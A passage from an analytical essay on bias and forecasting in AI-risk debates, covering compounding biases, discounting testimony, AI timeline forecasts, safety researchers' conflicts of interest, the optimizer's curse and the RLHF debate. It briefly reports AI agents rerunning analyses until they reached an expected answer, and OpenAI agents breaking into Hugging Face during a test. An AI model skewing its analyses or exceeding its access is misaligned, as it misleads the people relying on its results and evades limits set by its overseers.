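If an unbiased look at the evidence would leave someone at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the biases move her to odds of 6.6 to 1, or about 86% in Herd's table. He gives 58% for someone who works very hard to correct her biases, 69% for someone who selects evidence carefully but is attached to her own way of framing the question, and 97% for someone who makes no effort and lives in an echo chamber.

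If Herd is roughly right, two typical thinkers with opposite leanings could look at balanced evidence about AI and end up at 86% and 14%. That gap covers a large part of the range between real experts. Herd calls the figures very rough, but says he stands behind the claim that biases compound.

How the correlation adjustment is applied doesn't matter much. Independent pieces of evidence are combined by multiplying their Bayes factors, or equivalently adding the logarithms, so it is more natural to apply the 0.7 to the logarithm of the odds. This gives odds of 9.01^0.7 ≈ 4.66, or a probability of about 82% instead of 86%. For the echo chamber, the same change lowers 97% to about 95%.

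The direction of the biases matters much more. Suppose an employee would like to believe that her company is safe, but her friends all work for groups that warn about AI. Her friends' biases then divide the odds instead of multiplying them. Without a correlation adjustment, the total is 2.926 ÷ 3.08 ≈ 0.95, and she ends up at 49%, very close to what she would have believed from the evidence alone. Using a single correlation of 0.7 for everyone obscures the difference between her and a colleague whose friends all work at the company.

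It is also unclear how to turn an experimental result into a Bayes factor. Herd gives a factor of about 1.9 to people who are almost twice as likely to choose evidence that agrees with them. But suppose someone reads six articles on her own side and three on the other, and takes each at face value. If each article has a Bayes factor of 1.1, the three extra articles shift her odds by a factor of 1.1³ ≈ 1.3. If each has a Bayes factor of 1.5, the shift is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4. She can correct for some of this if she remembers that she chose the articles herself. Similarly, someone who rates an argument 12% higher because she agrees with it does not necessarily move her odds by 12%.

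The two selection factors contribute most of the total, and they may be the least relevant to experts. Herd notes that specialists usually know the main arguments on every side, although they still choose which ones to take seriously. If we set both selection factors to 1 and leave everything else unchanged, the result falls from 86% to about 66%.

Some biases may also appear in the table twice. Someone may judge an argument harshly because she remembers only the evidence against it, so experiments on judging evidence could already include some memory bias. Multiplying the two effects would then exaggerate the total. As a rough check, Herd points to gaps of 40 to 57 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on some factual questions, such as whether people are causing global warming. Gaps of that size are compatible with his model, but Little's problem applies to them too, because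 the two parties' voters also trust different sources and start from different beliefs.

So the table is a good reason to think that modest biases could add up to a large error where evidence is weak, but we can't use it to work out how biased any particular person is. The same factor would matter less if the evidence were strong. Dividing the odds of a true claim by 6.6 lowers its probability from 50% to 13%, but from 99% to only 94%.

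### Discounting testimony and rejecting an argument

Suppose a company's head of safety says that a new model is safe to release, and outsiders can't check. They have to rely on her testimony, so it matters how likely she would be to say this if it were false.

In an invented example, an expert with no stake would call the model safe 90% of the time if it was safe and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Her verdict of "safe" has a Bayes factor of 9, and should raise a listener's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 90%. An expert who owns a lot of shares might call the model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 50% of the time if it wasn't. Her verdict of "safe" has a Bayes factor of only 1.9, and should raise the listener's confidence from 50% to about 66%.

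The listener should discount what the shareholder says, but should not conclude the opposite. Even if she would call every model safe, her saying so would not be evidence either way. People make the mistake of concluding the opposite when they treat a company's reassurance as a sign of danger, or a campaigner's warning as a sign of safety.

The discount also depends on what the person says. In the same example, the shareholder calls the model unsafe 50% of the time if it is unsafe and 5% of the time if it is safe, so her warning has a factor of 10, slightly more than a warning from the expert with no stake. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence gains some weight in this way, though less than it would if money were the only motive, because a safety researcher may also win respect from his peers by being frank about danger. If someone's career depends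 on warning about AI, her admission that some danger is smaller than she had thought deserves extra weight.

An argument is different because people can check it for themselves. Barnett and colleagues claim that the genome holds far less information than a brain, and a biologist can check this without knowing that Mechanize's founders could become rich from faster AI. Their motive might be a reason to check the claim more carefully, but if the claim holds up, the motive no longer matters to it. Dawson's experiment suggests that people with a stake are worth listening to when they criticize the other side's arguments, because they will have looked harder for flaws.

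However, most real arguments include some testimony. A company that publishes ten reassuring test results also implies that it didn't leave out ten worrying ones. Readers can check the published results, but they have to trust the company about whether it left any out. The best remedy is to look at how the company reached its conclusion.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, showed how this can work by studying AI agents instead of people. He gave four agents identical invented medical data and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The agents were more likely to say yes when the exposure was labelled as drinking alcohol than when it was labelled as a COVID-19 vaccine. That alone could be rational, since alcohol is a more plausible cause. But records of the agents' work suggested that some ran more analyses, or chose different methods, until they got the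 answer they had expected. Yang calls this motivated reasoning, although the agents were protecting a prior belief and may not have wanted a particular answer.

Outside evaluators with access to an AI company's records could check its staff for bias in the same way. If staff repeated a test whenever a model failed it but accepted every pass at the first attempt, the evaluators would have evidence of bias that readers of the final report could not see. The same method would work on a safety group that kept changing a test until a model misbehaved.

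An argument also relies on testimony wherever its author has to estimate something. Anyone can judge whether Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe make sense, whoever employs him. But a reader who accepts his probability for a step without being able to check it is taking his word for it. He first published those probabilities years before he joined Anthropic, so a stake in the company can't explain them. If he lowered them now, it would be fair to ask whether his new job had played a part.

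## Overconfidence about when advanced AI will arrive

We may never know whether Carlsmith's probabilities were right, but enough forecasts of when AI would pass particular tests can now be checked against results to show some of the ways forecasters err. These errors matter because a policy that works well if advanced AI arrives in three years may be useless if it takes thirty.

### Two plans and three dates

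Suppose a government can fund one or both of two plans. Emergency powers to halt dangerous training runs could be ready within a year, but officials would design them around today's chips and companies, so the powers would slowly go out of date. A treaty with international inspectors would last longer, but would take about eight years to negotiate and staff. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points of catastrophic risk each plan would remove.

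| Plan | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 10 years | AI arrives in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Treaty with inspectors | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose also that each plan is worth its cost if it removes at least one point. An official who is sure that advanced AI is three years away will fund the emergency powers and reject the treaty, while one who is sure it is thirty years away will do the reverse. Someone who gives each date a one-in-three chance expects the emergency powers to remove 3 points and the treaty to remove 4, so she should fund both.

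She could be much surer than that and still keep the treaty. If she gave three years an 80% chance and the other two dates 10% each, the treaty would be worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.2 points. Someone equally sure of thirty years would expect only 0.9 points from the emergency powers and would narrowly reject them. Planning for a wide range of dates can also waste money. If AI arrives in three years, the official who was sure of it will have saved what others spent on a treaty, but she needs good evidence to be that sure.

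Forecasters disagree about both when advanced AI will arrive and how wide the range of likely dates should be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three work at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that this would happen between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's range covers about three years and Lifland's more than forty, even though they share a model and most of their evidence. If Kokotajlo's range is right, a treaty that takes eight years looks very likely to come too late.

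These forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible. An official who expects laws, a pause or a shortage of money to slow them down should allow for later dates.

Another mistake is to treat the median as a deadline. Someone whose median is the end of 2028 thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive later, so a project that pays off in 2029 may keep nearly half its value. In November 2026, when several forecasters had just moved their dates to 2027, thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it fails when the crucial events come later.

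### How the question changes the answer

Officials who want to know when advanced AI will arrive often turn to surveys of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of an AI Impacts survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116.

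An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart, even though people were told in both to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would hold up science. The question about occupations came after others about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. (The most common kind of answer about the last job was computer and mathematical work, which looks odd given AI's progress in both since then.) Some people may also have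 thought about adoption, despite the instruction not to.

The forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Half the researchers received three probabilities, such as 50%, and supplied the years, while the other half received three future dates and supplied the probabilities. For machines doing every task, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The 2047 date gives both groups equal weight, because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

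When rewording the question moves the answer by decades, the respondents can't have had a precise date in mind. They also seemed unaware of how much they disagreed with one another. Their forecasts varied widely, but only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher.

But wording does not explain why the dates have moved. Even the longer answer, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. Surveys may therefore be better evidence that researchers have changed their minds than of when advanced AI will arrive.

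AI Impacts carried out the next survey in the series in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It repeated the pattern, with 56 years between its date for every task and its date for every occupation. If a minister saw only one of these dates, it might determine whether she wanted emergency powers or left the matter to her successors. According to Portfolio, the analysis covered 1,580 people, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers were about 21 months old when they appeared, a long time in such a fast-moving field.

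### From a 12-hour task to a year's work

Forecasters who distrust opinions can extend a measured trend instead. The best-known trend comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

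A person who works full time puts in about 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings from 12 hours to 2,000 is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4

METR has published different doubling times for different periods. Models released since 2024 give 89 days, while a longer trend that starts with GPT-2 in 2019 gives 207 days. The time needed is therefore

7.4 × 89 ≈ 659 days, or about 1.8 years

7.4 × 207 ≈ 1,532 days, or about 4.2 years

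A model would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in late 2027 on the faster trend and in spring 2030 on the slower one, counting from the release of Opus 4.6.

The faster trend is a better guide if something lasting changed in 2024, such as the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. But it covers fewer models and depends more on the longest horizons, which are the hardest to measure. The slower trend covers more years, but is partly based on models that could barely write a paragraph. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) chose doubling times between the two. Kokotajlo's estimate of a four-month doubling time would give about 2.5 years.

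METR distrusts its longest measurements because measuring a model's horizon requires both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the upper limit of its horizon was unclear, and METR's range ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy." In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

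For this extrapolation, though, the choice of trend matters more than the noise. Starting from 5 hours instead of 12 would lengthen the estimate from 1.8 years to 2.1, and starting from 66 hours would shorten it to 1.2. On the slower trend, those two starting points give 4.9 and 2.8 years. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled testers, a possibility that remains untested.

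The extrapolation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models were still progressing through part of that easier range in 2024, so future doublings may take somewhat longer than the trend's 89 days.

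Another objection, which Gary Marcus makes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that a 50% success rate is weak evidence of reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But the horizon at 80% has been growing at a similar rate, and it reached 3 hours in April 2026. From there, the same arithmetic gives 2,000 hours in 2.3 or 5.3 years, so the stricter standard delays the date by about eight months on the faster trend and sixteen on the slower one. Requiring 99% success might delay it much longer, but nobody has the data to tell.

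It is harder to say what a 2,000-hour horizon would mean. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that METR's original tasks differed from real work. A computer could score every task, none involved dealing with other people or AI agents, and few penalized a single mistake. When the original study appeared in 2025, many readers took it to mean that AGI would arrive within five years, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that it revealed little about AGI.

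METR has since tried to close this gap with an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Models still did worse at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore manage a year's worth of well-defined programming and still be poor at choosing what to research.

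Forecasters have to guess how long a horizon fully automated coding would require. Kokotajlo once thought it would take an 80% horizon of three years, but cut this to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or half a year at his preferred rate. By August, he and his colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to automated coding. They also noted sharp disagreement about whether the trend should speed up as models improve. Extrapolating the trend gives an exact date only after the forecaster has chosen a doubling time, a success rate and a required horizon.

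### Forecasts that have come due

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Many came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had underestimated it too, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Someone who heard that something would happen in six months and assumed six to eighteen would have done well.

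| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
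| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution.

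Funding may reward people who predict early dates, as Taylor argued, but these forecasters mostly erred in the opposite direction. Most of the predictions about 2025 that she checked overestimated progress, though her collection may over-represent people who expect dramatic progress. A panel that asks everyone the same questions avoids much of that selection effect.

However, the misses in the table are not independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend, so a single mistake made many forecasts too low. If progress had slowed, the same people's forecasts might have been too high in every row.

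A forecast can also be too low without being overconfident, because a forecaster who gives a wide range can miss the middle of it badly and still be well calibrated. In three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range, while the other two forecasts were far too slow. If these were 80% ranges, he should have expected about four to contain the outcome. Three is a little worse, but five forecasts are too few to show overconfidence.

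Past revisions are another way to test forecasts. A forecaster who makes good use of her evidence can't predict which way she will next revise her date, because if she expects to move it earlier next year, she should move it earlier now. AI Impacts' date for machines doing every task has moved earlier in three surveys in a row, and the Metaculus median for the first general AI system has also moved much earlier since 2022. These repeated shifts in one direction suggest that people reacted too slowly, although one surprise, the success of language models, probably caused most of the change.

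### The revisions of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating coding in 2027 and reaching superintelligence later that year. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because the possible dates can extend far into the future but not into the past. Readers who took 2027 as the median thought the forecasters were more confident than they were.

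At the end of 2025 they pushed their dates later. Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and his date was now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In April 2026 they estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. But coding systems had improved faster than they expected, so Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August they put the pace at 70–90%, and their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, respectively.

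They also wrote in August that they felt "somewhat more confident". Three methods had given similar dates for automated coding. One extended METR's horizons, another used the revenue of AI companies, and the third used the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. In a simple version of this third method, Kokotajlo assumed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that coding would be automated at a twentyfold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

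log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

and gives May 2028.

Less than three months later, METR published a study that surprised them. Anthropic had given METR's researchers access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of this acceleration came from using AI in research.

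Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, even the forecast with the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now thought that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimated that the speed-up put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario they had considered too fast all year.

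One surprise can't show that they were overconfident, because about one in 25 events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance will happen. But Lifland had given automated coding only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, and three months later he thought that a more demanding milestone would probably arrive that year. The agreement between the three methods was also weaker evidence than it looked, because all three fed into the same model of how AI speeds up research, and an error in that model could skew all three results.

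Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Before the study, people had also disagreed about whether AI could make research much faster. In a pilot study described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts on AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that six years of recent progress would soon happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. METR's researchers are outsiders who saw what the staff see, and their findings moved them towards the staff's view on this question.

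The November forecasts could still be an overreaction. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, which is what Greenblatt expected. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. One of the new extrapolations uses employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Staff using the newest internal model put this at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, but METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. But METR's figure describes October 2026, and the speed-up could grow as AI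 takes over more of the research.

thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He was also surprised that so many others were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research.

### Capable systems and a changed economy

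The forecasters who badly underestimated AI's test scores predicted its economic effects more accurately. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that there has been none.

Part of the reason is that progress looks steadier on ordinary work than on software tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on how well AI did thousands of text-based tasks from their jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In about the same period, METR's horizon for software, which is the length of task AI can complete at a fixed success rate, rose from under 40 minutes to about 3 hours. The two results can both be right, because Mertens and colleagues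 fix the length of the task and measure the success rate instead. They expect that, if the trend continues, AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88–97% of the time by 2030.

Employers then have to adopt the systems, which Scott Alexander forecasts separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from then until AI does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives it an even chance of lasting less than ten years. On these figures, even if AGI arrived in 2027, it would have only a 50% chance of doing half of all knowledge work by 2037. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after they became useful, though AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers'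 did.

People who confuse the two dates can be overconfident in either direction. A sceptic may see normal employment figures and conclude that AI has stalled, while an enthusiast may see a jump in test scores and expect mass unemployment the following year. The two dates also matter for different policies. A government can time retraining and unemployment benefits by how quickly employers adopt AI, but it needs rules on how companies test and contain their most capable models much earlier, because a model can do serious damage before any employer uses it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when they were not working for any customer.

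## Whether safety researchers overrate their own work

Safety researchers also make forecasts, because choosing a project means guessing how much risk it will remove. They may badly want to do the work, and they may never learn whether they guessed right.

### Researchers who enjoy machine learning

In 2025, Michael Dickens, who writes about charity and AI risk, listed conflicts of interest among people who work on AI safety. One was that many safety researchers trained in machine learning, enjoy it, and conclude that machine-learning research is the best way to make AI safe, though this research often makes AI systems more capable. A pause in AI development would stop them doing it. Dickens wondered whether researchers who oppose a pause have ethical reasons or are protecting their careers.

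Dickens also listed financial incentives. Many safety researchers work or have worked at AI companies and stand to gain from faster progress. The same is true of some people who decide which research to fund. After a brief look, he saw financial conflicts at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. Some people had also told him that they wanted AI soon because it might let them live forever, even if it raised their risk of dying. He assumed that others felt the same but didn't say so.

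Dickens gave readers reasons to distrust him too. He valued future people as much as people alive today, so he would accept a delay that hurt the living. He also thought the companies' current plans had about a two-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe, which might have made him too pessimistic about some strategies.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that many of his colleagues were there mainly to reduce the risk of extinction. He said they often asked whether their team's work was focused enough on that risk, and some gave up credit for work they thought mattered. He added that they could find enjoyable machine-learning jobs in many other places if that was all they wanted.

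This is some evidence that they are sincere, but sincere people can still be biased. Someone who fears extinction and loves machine learning will want a job that combines the two, and she can take one with a clear conscience only if she believes that machine-learning research reduces the risk. If she decided that the world mostly needed better laws, she would care just as much about extinction but would have to give up work she loves.

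Nearly all the pressures on Dickens's list push in the same direction, a weakness it shares with Taylor's essay on timelines. Cause and effect may also be reversed, as some people learned machine learning because they had already concluded that safety work needed it.

### Dismissing research because one wants a ban

People who campaign for a ban on building superintelligence have the opposite temptation. A reliable way to control advanced AI would weaken the case for a ban, so they may be too quick to believe that safety research is useless or harmful.

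Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety researchers should not work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He thought they could never catch up with engineers who keep making AI systems larger and more complicated. He also said that their methods help the companies sell products, that managers can move them onto commercial work, and that their presence makes the companies look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers.

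Most of these are reasons to do the research somewhere else. Only the claim that researchers can never catch up, if true, would mean the research itself is pointless. Whether it is true depends on how hard the technical problem is, which nobody can settle by looking at how companies behave. A commenter replied that if a worried researcher turned down a job, the company would hire someone less worried and look almost as responsible. Ellen answered that a community refusing together could achieve more than one person refusing alone.

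A person can want a ban and still value the research, because the ban may never happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a ban, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% with a ban and 30% without one. The overall risk is then 25%. Now suppose that research would cut the risk without a ban to 27%, but would also make politicians less likely to pass one. If the chance of a ban falls to p, the overall risk is

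5p + 27(1 − p) = 27 − 22p

which is above 25% only if p is below about 9%. On these figures, the research does harm only if it more than halves the chance of a ban. A campaigner may believe that it does, but she needs evidence about politics to show it. Pointing out that the companies are reckless isn't enough.

### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Researchers can overrate their own projects even when they have no motive to. Suppose a research leader honestly estimates the value of ten projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if she overestimates projects no more often than she underestimates them, the one she picks probably ranked first partly because she overestimated it, so it will tend to be less valuable than she expected.

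Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

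Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value of a typical project:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × typical value

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (σₑ ÷ σₜ)²)

Here σₜ is the standard deviation of the projects' true values, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are large compared with the real differences between projects, α is small and the estimate gets little weight.

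Suppose that the ten projects are worth zero on average, that their true values have a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 2. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the best-looking project appears to be worth

1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 3.4

Since α = 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2, its true value is on average

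0.2 × 3.4 ≈ 0.7

The leader should still choose it, because a project picked at random would be worth nothing. But she will expect about five times the value she gets. If every research leader chooses this way, most of them will think their own project is unusually valuable, even if none of them enjoys the work or owns any shares. A campaigner who picked a ban from a list of ten policies will overrate it for the same reason.

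The curse does more damage when some estimates are much less reliable than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the evaluator's estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the projects and 200 for the other half, the speculative ones. A speculative project has the highest estimate 93% of the time and is usually the wrong choice. The evaluator would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative projects. The correction multiplies the reliable estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative project has to look four times as good as a reliable one to be chosen.

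Applied to AI safety, this seems to favour studying how today's models cheat in tests over developing a theory of how to align a superintelligence, since the value of the theory is much harder to estimate. But supporters of the theory may reply that speculative projects differ more in their true value as well, because most achieve nothing and a few could be decisive. If their true values had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, α would be 0.8 for them too, and they would face no extra penalty. (With a few decisive successes the true values wouldn't follow a bell curve, so this simple formula would be only a rough guide.)

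### When the correction is a guess as well

To use the formula, the research leader needs to know how much the projects' true values vary, but nobody has observed any of those values. If she wrongly thinks their standard deviation is 2, she will use an α of 0.5 and value her favourite project at 1.7, more than twice what it is worth. If she thinks the standard deviation is 0.5, she will value the project at only 0.2. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the correction is guaranteed to remove the bias only if the assumed prior is the true one.

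A wrong guess about the typical project is even more serious, because it can make a harmful project look good. Suppose that the average safety project is worth −1, because it speeds up AI by more than it helps, and that everything else is as before. The best-looking of ten projects will appear to be worth about 2.4. Its true value will be

0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 × (−1) ≈ −0.3

A leader who assumes the average project is worth zero will correct her estimate to about 0.5 and go ahead. So an optimist and a pessimist about safety research can apply the same formula to the same estimates and reach opposite decisions, and each has an incentive to choose the prior that supports the decision they prefer.

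Statisticians can sometimes learn the prior from data. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) pools the results of many experiments and adjusts the correction for each one. GiveWell, which recommends charities, can check many of its estimates against randomised trials. It multiplies one estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups of a single experiment. Safety researchers have no comparable data, because nobody has measured how much each of a collection of safety projects changed the chance of catastrophe.

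The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If the leader has the wrong timeline, she may overrate all ten projects by the same amount, which wouldn't affect her choice among them.

### What human feedback cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case in which people disagree about whether a safety project did more harm than good. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended doing so in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers learn more about how a simple solution fails by building it than by speculating. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help people judge their answers, also use many of the same components.

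He thought that safety research contributes little to AI progress, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He also argued that holding back the method would have achieved little. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then reacted more suddenly, so faster progress later would have cancelled most of the delay. This argument needs careful checking, because a researcher could use it whether their work had brought AI forward by a day or by a year.

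In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He put himself among the 100 people who had done the most to accelerate AI in those years, but not in the top ten, and thought he might have made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, objected that training on human feedback was the main difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to that training. Christiano thought people were impressed because ChatGPT was free and easy to talk to, and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

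Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, so the $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks, because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and that ChatGPT might have started a race between Google and Microsoft.

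Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own contribution over four years, while Habryka's estimate of weeks covers the release of ChatGPT, which many people built. If the method deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Habryka's figure implies about four to eight weeks for everyone who worked on the method combined.

If losing a month adds 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of risk, as in the earlier calculation of net value, losing three days adds about 0.01 to 0.03 points, and losing four to eight weeks adds roughly 0.1 to 0.55. To calculate the net effect, we would also need to know how much risk the method removed, and Christiano gave no figure. His defence is persuasive if the benefit was large, but a reader who doubts that the method helps with superintelligence has no reason to accept even a small increase in risk.

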